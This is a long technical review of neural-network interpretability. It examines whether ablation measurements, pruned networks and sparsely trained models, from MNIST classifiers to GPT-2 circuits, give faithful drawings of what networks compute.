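Even a perfect measurement of what happens when one edge goes can mislead. Take a node that returns the larger of two inputs, max(x₁, x₂), and another that returns 10x₁ − 10x₂. Suppose the two inputs always have the same value, and that on one example both are 1. Deleting an edge sets its signal to zero:

| | max(x₁, x₂) | 10x₁ − 10x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both edges present | 1 | 0 |
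| Without the edge from x₁ | 1 | −10 |
| Without the edge from x₂ | 1 | 10 |
| Without either edge | 0 | 0 |

The two edges into the maximum are redundant, so deleting either one alone changes nothing, but deleting both loses the whole output. The two edges in the subtraction cancel each other, so each seems vital when judged alone, but deleting both changes nothing.

The cross terms that Optimal Brain Damage leaves out would account for the cancellation. If the error is half the squared change in output, each edge of the subtraction scores 50 on this example, so the predicted increase in error from deleting both is 100. The missing cross term is −100, which brings the total to the correct value of zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon would delete one edge and add its weight of 10 to the other's −10, which leaves a weight of zero and so no connection.

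Scoring all the edges once and then deleting every edge with a low score can remove a redundant edge along with its backup. Recalculating the scores after each deletion avoids this, since the remaining edge into the maximum gets a high score once its duplicate is gone. Testing every pair in advance is rarely possible, because a million edges form about 500 billion pairs. Pair tests can also miss redundancy, since a function can have three or more backups.

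Recalculation doesn't make the choice between redundant edges any less arbitrary. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network to distinguish eastbound from westbound toy trains by seven features. Either of two simple rules was enough to identify the eastbound trains: they had a long car and a triangular load, or they had an open car and white wheels. When the network was pruned to two inputs, each of the 100 runs kept one of these pairs. The resulting drawing shows a correct rule, but a reader could easily conclude that the missing features were useless.

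### Self-repair in language models

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar behavior in language models, where knocking out one attention layer increases the effect of another. For anyone drawing a circuit, this raises the question of whether the responsible component is the layer that did the work in the intact model or the layers that compensate when it is removed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared two measurements of individual attention heads on ordinary text. The first is the head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next word. The second is how much that score falls when they replace the head's output with one from unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but the score falls by only 0.2, they call the difference of 0.3 self-repair. An edge drawn from the first measurement would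 then be two and a half times as thick as one drawn from the second.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of self-repair came from a normalisation step that rescales the sum of all the components' outputs. Removing one component tends to make this sum smaller, so the step amplifies the rest. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

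Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it is cancellation. In the example above, suppose another component always subtracts 60% of what the head adds. The head adds 0.5 and the other component subtracts 0.3, for a net effect of 0.2. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5. This looks like a repair of 0.3, but no component has taken over the head's job.

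To test this, Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the model's preference for the correct answer. They gradually varied the signal in these neurons from its normal value to its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured the contributions of later units (such as neurons) whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth or falsity.

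Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had contributions that reliably rose or fell with it, and 52 of those worked against it. The contributions changed almost linearly with signal strength. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A backup that switched on only after a loss should have produced a bend or a jump.

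This is good evidence that the opposition already exists in the intact model, at least for this task and these units. It is weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because the study covers one kind of question with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose the units for their readable connection to truth and falsity. In this study, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, so the two studies may be measuring partly different things.

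A drawing of the network's normal operation could reasonably omit a backup edge, which may carry almost nothing until another edge fails. But omitting a counterweight, which is always active, would exaggerate the effect of the component it opposes.

### What replaces the missing signal

An ablated edge still has to deliver some number to the next node. Zero ablation supplies zero, mean ablation supplies the average over a dataset, and resampling ablation supplies the signal from another, randomly chosen example. For one edge, the average squared change in the receiving node's total is:

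| Replacement | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| Zero | w² × (variance + squared average of the signal) |
| The average | w² × variance |
| The signal from a random example | 2 × w² × variance |

If the signal is constant but not zero, replacing it with its average or a resampled value correctly shows no effect, but replacing it with zero shows one. This error made H1 seem important. Researchers often object to zeroing in language models for the same reason. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason for zero to be neutral, and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that a zero can be unusual enough to send a strong signal.

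The choice can also affect how many components a drawing includes. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a circuit needed more components to perform well when the rest were set to zero. According to the paper, this is because all the components write to a shared signal, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive.

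Suppose that, on Ahmad and colleagues' scale, a neuron's signal is 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. The neutral value is 2, and zero is twice as far from it as 1 is. Zeroing the neuron on a true statement therefore sends a "false" signal twice as strong as usual, rather than removing the information.

The average isn't always neutral either. Suppose a signal is −1 on half of the examples and 1 on the other half, and the later nodes compute its absolute value. The output is always 1. The average signal is 0, which never occurs, and inserting it changes the output to 0. Resampling inserts −1 or 1, so the output stays 1. Resampling gives the more sensible answer here, because the output doesn't depend on which of the two values the edge carries.

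Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between ablation deleting information that the network needs and ablation "spoofing" the network by inserting false or inconsistent information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the network's predictions least. In the absolute-value example, that constant would be 1 or −1, and the measured effect would be zero.

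They tried it on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For a typical component, using the best constant had 11% of the effect of using zero, 33% of the effect of using the average, and 18% of the effect of resampling. The best constant is bound to have the smallest effect, since that is how they choose it. But its ranking of the components was also the closest to that of a more targeted test, in which the replacement comes from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with that test was 0.91 for the best constant, 0.83 for both the average and resampling, and 0.59 for zero. Much of the importance that zero ablation measures may therefore come from the choice of zero as the replacement.

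### "No effect" on which data?

The variance in the table above is calculated over a collection of examples, so an edge's effect depends on that collection. Deleting H1 and correcting the bias is harmless for inputs between 0 and 1, but the output node's total would be off by about 0.3 if the first input were −9 and the second 0. Mozer and Smolensky's exception node matters for only one of the 16 possible inputs. If that input were missing from the test data, the node would appear to have no function.

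The same problem arises when an ablation replaces each signal with its value from a paired prompt. One of Gao and colleagues' tasks is to decide whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name but differ in the variable's type. The part of the network that copies the name therefore keeps the correct name after the replacement, and the test finds no effect, although the model needs this part to solve the task.

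Gao and colleagues therefore replace signals with their averages over all the training text, not just the prompts for one task. If a signal is constant within the task but has a different average over all the training text, its edge now has an effect equal to w² times the squared difference between the two averages. This makes the circuits larger but more complete. They also tried the stricter requirement that the model should still do the task when the omitted nodes take any of the values they take during training, and found it much harder to satisfy. The blank space in their diagrams means that the model can still do the task when the omitted nodes are held at their averages. It doesn't mean that those nodes can't affect the task.

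The effect of deleting an edge also depends on what we measure. Mozer and Smolensky measure the error against the correct answers, while Li and Janson mainly compare the network with its own original predictions. Suppose the correct answer is 5 and deleting an edge changes the output from 4 to 6. The absolute error is 1 before and after, so the edge has no relevance by Mozer and Smolensky's measure, even though the output has changed by 2.

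### Hidden or dashed

A plot of a pruned network can hide the pruned edges or show them as dashed lines. Plotnet hides them by default, and the NeuralNetTools manual includes examples of both for a network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon.

Hiding pruned edges gives the clearest view of the network as it now works, but a reader can't tell whether a missing connection was pruned or never existed. A pruned edge was available during training and was removed because it counted as dispensable under a particular criterion on particular data. A connection that never existed reflects the designer's choices, not what the network learned.

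Dashed lines show which connections pruning removed, and whether it cut off a whole input or only some of its paths. They don't show how large the removed weights were, or whether each edge was useless, redundant or part of a cancelling pair. They also need a caption, because dashes can mean other things. In Hassibi and Stork's drawing of the "exclusive or" network, a dashed line is an active connection with a negative weight.

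Neither version shows where pruning moved a deleted edge's contribution. The networks in the manual's pruning example come from the R function mlp, for which plotnet draws no biases, so the plot can't show any constant that pruning moved into a bias. If someone drew the two-input example after deleting H1, the version that hides pruned edges would show one hidden node, and the dashed version would also show H1, with four broken lines around it. With either version, a reader would need the output bias before and after pruning to discover that H1 had been supplying a constant −0.52.

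## Does pruning a trained network show what it learned?

A drawing of a pruned network can show every remaining edge, so a reader can in principle follow the whole computation from input to output. In 2020, researchers tried this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

### A digit classifier with 539 weights

The network learned from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of the digits 0 to 9. It had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU nodes each and 26,432 weights, of which 25,088 were in the first layer because every image has 784 pixels. It classified over 95% of the test images correctly. The researchers pruned it to 539 weights, about 2% of the original, and left the 74 biases alone. The pruned network still got 90.5% of the images right.

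The researchers drew the pruned network as a flow graph, with a separate vertex for each multiplication, addition and activation function. The graph had 963 vertices and 1,173 edges. It had more edges than the network had weights because a signal needs one edge to enter a multiplication and another to leave it. Even with 98% of the weights removed, they found it difficult to get any insight from the graph.

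Each node in the first hidden layer has one weight per pixel, so drawing its weights as an image instead of as lines helped. Drawing a separate graph for each digit, with only the parts that affect that digit's output, also helped. Some of the images showed recognisable shapes, but others looked like random pixels, and the later layers were still hard to follow.

An image takes up the same space whether or not its weights are sparse, so the researchers left the first layer unpruned and cut the other two layers to a fraction of their previous size. This network kept 95% of its weights and had an accuracy of 93.5%, but its graphs were much simpler. It was harder to tell what each image detected, but much easier to see how the later layers combined the results. The number of remaining weights is therefore a poor measure of how readable a network is.

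This network's output for the digit 2 was always −2.39. The network picks the digit with the largest output, so it answers "2" whenever the other nine all fall below −2.39. Any classifier can hold one output constant without changing its answers, because subtracting the same number from every output doesn't change which is largest. But a reader who looks for the edges that detect a 2 won't find any, because what the network learned about 2s is in the edges to the other nine outputs.

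A reader of the published graphs noticed that the network mostly identifies digits by ruling out the others. For example, ink near the bottom edge counts against a 1. The reader attributed this to MNIST placing each digit's centre of mass in the middle of the image. A 7 is top-heavy, so its stem reaches lower than a 1 does. If this is right, a 1 shifted toward the bottom of the image should get a lower score, and a network trained on digits centred differently should need a different strategy. The reader offered this as an interpretation and did not report a test.

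Other readers were less sure that the method has a future. One suggested that anyone who wants a sparse graph of readable steps should train a decision tree instead. Another liked that the graphs leave nothing out, but noted that this soon makes them too complicated as networks grow.

The method failed even on a small convolutional network, which slides the same small grids of weights across the whole image. After the researchers pruned it from 29,742 weights to 187, the network was only 80% accurate, yet its graph for the digit 7 alone still had 1,659 vertices. The network applies each first-layer weight at 676 positions, so a single weight can produce hundreds of edges.

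They had more success with CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. In the graph of the pruned network, nothing depended on the cart's velocity, and the program still got the maximum score. The graph therefore shows that the task doesn't require this input, but not whether the network used it before pruning.

### Whose structure does the graph show?

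The digit classifier raises the same doubt more strongly because of how the researchers pruned it. They used a procedure from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018):

1. Train the network.
2. Delete the smallest weights.
3. Reset the surviving weights to the random values they had before training.
4. Train the smaller network from there.

The hypothesis is that a large random network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that can reach about the same accuracy as the full network when trained alone. The procedure was a way to find such subnetworks, in the hope of training with less compute and understanding training better. Its drawback as a way to explain the original network is that step 3 discards all the trained weights. The original network influences the final graph only through the choice of edges, and everything else comes from the second round of training.

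A network of similar size pruned without retraining needed far more of its weights than the digit classifier did. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) trained MNIST classifiers of several sizes and deleted the smallest weights in each layer, 2% at a time, until accuracy fell by 5%. Their smallest network had 23,920 weights, nearly as many as the one in the flow graphs, and needed 70.6% of them, or about 16,900. The retrained network needed 539 for a similar loss of accuracy.

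The two groups trained their networks differently, so the comparison is rough, but retraining is the most likely reason for most of the thirtyfold difference. The graph with 539 weights probably shows a compact way of recognising digits that the original network didn't use.

Schoots and colleagues wanted to know whether a network uses more weights than its task requires simply because it has them. They trained networks of five widths until all had the same error. If the task alone determined how many weights a network needs, the number would be the same at every width once the network is large enough:

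| Width | Weights in the network | Share needed | Weights needed | Share expected if the task alone mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 23,920 | 70.6% | 16,900 | 100% |
| 0.5× | 125,600 | 50.7% | 63,700 | 91.0% |
| 1× | 266,200 | 43.3% | 115,300 | 43.3% |
| 2× | 592,400 | 39.0% | 231,000 | 19.5% |
| 5× | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 621,800 | 6.0% |

The widest network needed about 37 times as many weights as the narrowest for the same task. Even after pruning, it was larger than the network of width 2× was before pruning. In residual networks, which have extra connections that skip layers, the share of weights needed was between 53% and 55% at every width. Deleting the smallest weights isn't the best possible way to prune, so the networks may need fewer weights than this. Still, the number of edges that survive such pruning depends heavily on the network's size, so it isn't a reliable measure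 of how complicated the task is.

Schoots and colleagues considered three explanations. Weights that start small may stay small and unimportant, wider networks may compute different functions, or wider networks may divide the work among more specialised nodes. Their evidence was preliminary and differed between types of network.

Even without retraining, the surviving edges may be only one of several good selections. In another toy experiment, a network with 20 hidden nodes learned whether a point lies inside a circle. Four of the nodes did not respond to the input and acted as a bias, and each of the others ruled out points too far in some direction. The experimenter switched off random sets of nodes, which usually made the network much worse. But when the remaining nodes did comparatively well, the switched-off nodes usually did comparatively well on their own too, so a drawing of either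 set would look like the network's solution. This is probably because a good selection has nodes on all sides of the circle, which leaves a balanced set behind.

The choice of which edges to keep can also reflect what the network learned. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) examined image classifiers that had been pruned and then had their surviving weights reset to their original random values. Some neurons already responded to simple concepts such as colours. Because the weights were random, this structure had to come from the deletions, an idea known as "masking is learning". So a lottery ticket may preserve part of what the first round of training found.

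### Would random edges have done as well?

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, tested whether the retrained network's accuracy depends on which edges are kept. In one test, they used data with random labels and scrambled pixels to choose which edges to keep, then trained the pruned network on the real images. In another, they kept the same number of edges in each layer but moved them to random positions. Neither change lowered accuracy for lottery tickets or for two other methods that start from untrained weights.

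They then decided in advance what share of edges each layer should keep, with larger shares in earlier layers, and chose the edges at random. These are their results for the network ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The unpruned network had an accuracy of 94.6%.

| Edges kept | Weights at the start of retraining | 90% pruned | 95% pruned | 98% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
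| Largest after training | Reset to their random values | 92.6% | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Random | Random | 93.0% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| Largest after training | Trained values | 94.1% | 93.0% | 90.8% |
| Largest after training | Trained values, shuffled within each layer | 92.4% | 91.3% | 88.5% |

Random edges did at least as well as lottery tickets. Keeping the trained weights gave better results. This advantage disappeared when Su and colleagues shuffled the weights among the same edges, so the useful information was in how the weights were matched to edges.

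A reader can learn little about the data from the blank spaces in a drawing of such a lottery ticket, beyond how many edges each layer needs. The thickness of the remaining lines is more informative, since it comes from training on the real images. But the test measures only accuracy. A lottery ticket and a random selection could be equally accurate and still compute their answers differently, so the chosen edges may contain information that retraining doesn't need.

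A newer method has since passed this kind of test. The tickets found in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) became less accurate when the edges in each layer were shuffled, especially in very sparse networks. They kept roughly the same share of edges in each layer as tickets from other methods, so their advantage probably came from which individual edges were kept. The 2020 result therefore applies to the methods tested at the time, and a drawing's caption needs to name the method that chose its edges.

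### Are pruned units easier to interpret?

Pruning could also make individual nodes clearer, even if the whole graph remains too large to follow. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested this on ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. They compared the regions where each unit was most active with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as colours, textures or objects. A unit counted as interpretable if the two sets of regions overlapped in more than 5% of their combined area. They examined 2,048 units in three separately trained networks, repeatedly deleting 20% of the weights and retraining from a point early in the original training.

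The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained. With further pruning, both that number and accuracy fell. Most of the weights were therefore unnecessary for accuracy or interpretability, but removing them didn't make the network more interpretable.

After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept. So only a little over half of the original labels would be right for the pruned network. Frankle and Bau point out that their retraining gave the network a chance to learn new concepts, so a gentler method might preserve more of the original ones.

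Some recent results are more encouraging. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, report "sweet spots" at which pruned networks score higher on interpretability, but these depend strongly on the type and size of the network. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) links moderate pruning of a smaller network, ResNet-18, to more focused saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a decision. It also reports that heavy pruning made the network's concepts worse.

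But such comparisons can mislead if the pruned network had extra training that the original didn't. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) therefore compares a pruned image classifier, DeiT-III, with both the original and a control copy that received the same extra training without pruning. One test measured how well the most influential units in the last block distinguished their own class from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original scored 0.853, the control 0.773, and the network with 70% of its weights pruned 0.791. Without the control, pruning would seem to have made the units less specific, but the extra training caused the drop and pruning slightly reversed it. In a second network, pruning had the opposite effect.

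Zhang also found a problem with a common test of saliency maps. The test deletes pixels in order of their supposed importance, and a map scores well if the network quickly loses confidence. Maps from pruned networks scored well, but these networks also lost confidence quickly when pixels were deleted in random order. The maps' advantage over random order fell from 0.18 in the original network to 0.14 after 70% pruning and 0.01 after 90%. The pruned networks were more fragile, and their maps were no better. This doesn't refute the two studies from 2025, which used other networks, but it is a good reason to want both controls before concluding that pruning makes explanations clearer.

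### Do pruned networks fall into modules?

A large graph would be easier to understand if it consisted of modules that a reader could study one at a time. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) looked for modules in networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, pruned to a tenth of their weights. He used an algorithm to divide the nodes into groups, aiming to put strong edges inside the groups and weak ones between them.

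The measure of success is the probability that an edge picked at random from a group leads out of that group. The group is picked first, at random, and then one of the edges attached to its nodes, with thicker edges more likely in proportion to their weight. For comparison, Filan shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and divided each shuffled network into groups in the same way.

With four groups and networks trained on MNIST, the probability was 50%, compared with 51% after shuffling. With dropout, which temporarily switches off random nodes during training, it was 46%, again compared with 51%. All ten networks trained with dropout were more modular than every one of their shuffled copies, as were seven of the ten trained without it. This is good evidence that modules exist, but they are very weak. About half of the weight still crosses from one group to another, so a reader couldn't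 study a group by itself. An earlier account of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described the networks as "still rather monolithic". It also reported that five of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 were less modular than all their shuffled copies.

Modules also don't have to correspond to meaningful parts of the data. Filan trained networks on images of pure noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks couldn't learn the labels, and after pruning they were no more modular than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 images, the networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and all ten were more modular than their shuffled copies and about as modular as networks trained on real digits. Modules therefore seem to appear when a network fits its data, even if the data are noise.

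In networks trained on real images, deleting a module often reduced accuracy more than deleting random nodes from the same layer. But the modules did not seem to specialise in particular classes. So seeing two clusters in a drawing of the digit classifier is no reason to think that one recognises 3s and the other 8s.

Zhang's 2026 experiments confirmed that pruning makes a network's weights more modular. The gap between the network's modularity score and that of its shuffled copies doubled from 0.27 to 0.54 after 70% pruning and reached 1.03 after 90%. To test whether pruning also makes decisions simpler, Zhang searched for class circuits. A class circuit is a set of nodes that can reproduce the network's decision about whether an image belongs to one class, such as American alligators, while all other nodes stay at their average values.

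In the original network, the average class circuit contained 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes, or about 11,100. In the pruned networks, it contained slightly more, between 15.6% and 15.9%. The pruned circuits had far fewer edges, but only because pruning had removed edges throughout the network.

The exact circuit sizes depend on the search method. When Zhang replaced missing signals with values from other images instead of averages, one of the 90%-pruned networks no longer had clearly larger circuits. But none of the settings tested made the pruned circuits clearly smaller. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller in language models kept sparse throughout training than in comparable dense models. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity, while pruning only removes weights from an already organised computation.

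The circuits of the unpruned network did help predict damage. Zhang deleted 70% of the weights without retraining, which lowered accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the probability the network gave to the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42%. These circuits evidently contain what each class depends on, though nobody could read a drawing with 11,100 nodes.

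### Intact edges can do the wrong thing

A circuit can also remain after pruning but stop working. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences like those Li and Janson used. Each names two people, then repeats one name, and the model should finish with the other. Earlier research had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. The unpruned model preferred the correct name in 94.8% of sentences.

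Faumi and Sumanathilaka deleted 30% of the neurons outside the attention heads without retraining the model. All 26 heads kept their weights, so a diagram of them would look the same before and after. But the model now ranked the correct name above the wrong one in only 17.7% of sentences, far below chance. The heads that normally copy the correct name into the answer had begun to copy the wrong one. One of them gave 60% of its attention to the repeated name and 12% to the correct one.

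The most plausible explanation is that the heads received faulty signals from the damaged parts of the model. Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue for this, but they attribute the damage to losing the largest neurons and describe a method that removes the smallest, so the cause is less certain than the effect. The pruning also harmed the model's ability to predict text in general, so the result may not apply to careful pruning with retraining. Still, it shows that intact edges aren't enough to conclude that a circuit still works.

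### Recovering a known graph

None of these experiments can check a whole drawing for accuracy, because nobody knows the true structure of a photograph classifier. Young, Andrews and colleagues (2020) made this check possible in *Learning Latent Causal Structures with a Redundant Input Neural Network* by generating data from a graph they had designed. They were motivated by cancer research, where mutations change the activity of proteins, which then change the activity of genes. Scientists can measure the mutations and the genes, but usually not the proteins in between, so the team hoped a network's hidden nodes would reveal them.

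The designed graph had 16 inputs, 16 outputs and two layers of hidden causes. Some inputs acted on the first hidden layer and others directly on the second, so Young and colleagues gave their network a copy of the inputs at every hidden layer, which is what "redundant input" means. They pushed unnecessary weights toward zero, without deleting any, by adding the absolute value of every weight to the error during training.

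To read the trained network, the researchers multiplied the weights along every path from each hidden node to the outputs. This gave a pattern of the outputs each node affects, which they compared with the seven patterns in the designed graph. The table gives precision (the share of found patterns that were real) and recall (the share of real patterns that were found), each averaged over ten networks.

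| Data | Redundant-input network: precision, recall | Ordinary network: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.00, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.80 |
| Linear, much noise | 0.65, 0.87 | 0.34, 0.43 |
| Logical "or", much noise | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.88, 0.76 |
| Mixed logical rules, some noise | 0.81, 0.83 | 0.87, 0.79 |
| Logical "or", hidden among real cancer data | 0.37, 0.63 | 0.29, 0.59 |
| Mixed logical rules, hidden among real cancer data | 0.53, 0.80 | 0.57, 0.74 |

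Both kinds of network could recover much of the hidden structure from clean data, but around half or more of the patterns they found in the real cancer data were false. Both did much better at identifying which inputs affect which outputs, a task that doesn't require the hidden nodes to be right.

Prediction error did not show which network had found the right structure. On the noisy linear data, the redundant-input network found twice as many of the real patterns as the ordinary one, but their errors were nearly the same, at 9.19 and 9.31. Kingston and colleagues' time-series network had prominent edges from irrelevant inputs, yet its error was as low as that of the correct network.

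The scores also benefited from information that a scientist wouldn't have. Very few weights ended up at exactly zero, and many were between 0.0001 and 0.5, so Young and colleagues needed a threshold to decide which influences were real. They chose the one that best matched the designed graph. With real data there is no designed graph to match, and a different threshold could give a different result. They also accepted a pattern even if one of its 16 outputs was wrong. The results are best understood as showing what such a network can reveal under favourable conditions.

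### Which standard does each result meet?

The first section distinguished three things a reader might do with a drawing: name the inputs the network uses, state its rule, or predict its behaviour on new inputs. The results above meet these standards to different degrees:

| Result | Names the inputs | States the rule | Predicts new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit flow graphs | Yes, for the pruned network | Partly, for some digits | A reader's prediction, untested |
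| CartPole flow graph | Yes, for the pruned network | Not attempted | Not tested |
| Edges of the lottery tickets tested in 2020 | No | No | No |
| Interpretable units (Frankle and Bau) | No, only the concepts units respond to | No | Not tested |
| Modules (Filan) | No | No | Only that deleting a module often does extra harm |
| Class circuits of the unpruned network (Zhang) | No | No | Only which restored weights repair a class |
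| Redundant-input network (Young and colleagues) | Yes, in most cases | Partly: which outputs a hidden node affects, but not how | Not tested for the recovered graph |

The flow graphs come closest to showing a rule, but it is the pruned network's rule. Someone would have to test the original network to know whether it follows the same rule. For CartPole, an easy test would be to give the unpruned network a constant value for the cart's velocity and see whether it still pushes the cart the same way.

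## Are networks trained to be sparse easier to read?

A drawing of a network pruned after training may show a computation that the original network never used. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by making the network sparse during training, so that the sparse network itself learns the task.

### Two designs made to be drawn

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space and makes long connections cost more than short ones. Training adds this penalty to the prediction error:

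penalty = λ × (Σ length × |weight| + Σ layer gap × |bias|)

The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. An edge with weight 2 and length 3 adds as much to the penalty as one with weight 6 and length 1, and a bias adds as much as an equal weight on an edge that runs straight to the next layer. Every 200 steps, the program also swaps the positions of neurons within a layer if this lowers the penalty. The neurons keep their connections, so swapping them doesn't change the network's output.

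A node's position in a plotnet drawing doesn't depend on its weights, but with this training, neurons that work together end up close together. One network learned two unrelated formulas at once, (x₁ + x₃)³ and x₂² + sin(πx₄), and its drawing split into one half for each formula. The training raised the error from 0.0058 to 0.0074 on this task, and from 0.00012 to 0.0013, about elevenfold, on a formula with nested steps.

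Liu and colleagues draw every edge, without setting a threshold for negligible ones. Each line's thickness is proportional to the edge's weight divided by the largest weight in its layer. The drawings look sparse because the weakest lines are too thin to see, so the blank space may contain many small weights that still affect the output.

Seeing a network's modules also doesn't explain how they work together. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 (where 58 + 1 gives 0) had three separate modules in its drawing. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but losing one of three voters who agree doesn't change the result, so the modules must depend on each other more than voters do.

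In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether modular training also helps a program find circuits. The program searched digit classifiers for neurons that detect closed loops, by comparing 8s with 3s and 6s with 5s. Nainani reports that the program found better and sparser circuits in the modular networks, and found them faster. This doesn't show whether people find the drawings easier to read. In both pairs, the digit with the extra loop also has more ink at the lower left, so the program could have found neurons that detect that ink instead.

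Liu and Tegmark also helped design Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (2024), in which each edge carries a learned curve instead of a single weight. The nodes only add up their inputs, so a reader can look along a path for familiar curves, such as a square or a sine. An edge's strength is the average absolute value of its curve's output over the data. Plots show weaker edges more faintly, and pruning deletes a node if either its strongest incoming edge or its strongest outgoing edge is below a cut-off.

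Unlike a weight, this strength doesn't depend on the units of the input. But a curve that returns 5 for every input has a strength of 5 and is drawn dark, although a constant could replace it. A strong edge can also lead to a node that has little effect on the output. The designers later switched to a score computed backwards from the output. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) compared the accuracy of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and ordinary networks of the same size or using the same amount of computation. The ordinary networks did better on images, text and sound, while the Kolmogorov-Arnold networks did better only on formulas.

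### A language model made mostly of zeros

Gao and colleagues, who found the string-closing circuit described earlier, applied sparse training to transformers, the usual type of language model. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each place in the list is called a channel. Attention heads and layers of neurons alternately read from the channels and add their results to them.

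After each training step, the program keeps only the largest entries in each weight matrix, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense model and reduces the number of entries it keeps over the first half of training. It prunes the biases and token embeddings in the same way. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough.

A weight's size is a poor guide for pruning a finished network, but here training continues after every cut, so the remaining weights can adapt. The removed weights are exactly zero, so nobody has to choose a threshold for which edges to draw. One part of the model, a table of which tokens usually follow which, stays dense so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

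If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the models worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduces both circuit size and prediction error.

### Finding the circuit for one task

The models in the main comparison still have between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, far too many to draw. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. In one task, the model must use a file's name to choose between "r" for reading and "w" for writing. In another, it must choose "in" or a colon, depending on whether a loop began with "for" or "while".

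The search gives every node a number between −1 and 1, called a mask. If the number is positive, the node works normally. If it is negative, the node's signal is fixed at its average over the training text. A second round of training adjusts the masks, but not the weights, to reduce

task error + k × number of nodes kept

where k sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The target error is 0.15, which a model would get if it always gave the correct answer a probability of about 86%. The same nodes stay on for every prompt. The program also rescales and shifts the pruned model's final scores, and Gao and colleagues say it's unclear whether this is justified in general.

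On average, the sparse models' circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models with the same error on ordinary code. Part of this difference may come from counting edges instead of nodes. Ten nodes that each connect to ten others have 100 edges, but the same ten nodes have 20 if each connects to only two. The circuits in Zhang's pruned image classifiers had far fewer edges than those in the unpruned originals but no fewer nodes.

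A replication suggests that sparse training does more than this. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) measured circuit size by counting nodes in small models trained on children's stories. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

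### Nine edges that close a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must end with one, and the same is true of single quotes. These are the nine edges of the circuit for this task:

| Part of the model | Edges | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, input | Channel 205 to neuron 2790; channel 207 to neuron 863 | Neuron 2790 detects single quotes and neuron 863 detects double quotes |
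| Neurons, output | Each neuron to channels 985 and 460 | 985 is positive for either quote; 460 is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones |
| Attention head, input | Channel 985 to the key; channel 460 to the value | The key marks where the quote is, and the value holds its type |
| Attention head, output | The value to channel 83 | The quote's type reaches the last token and favours the matching quote |

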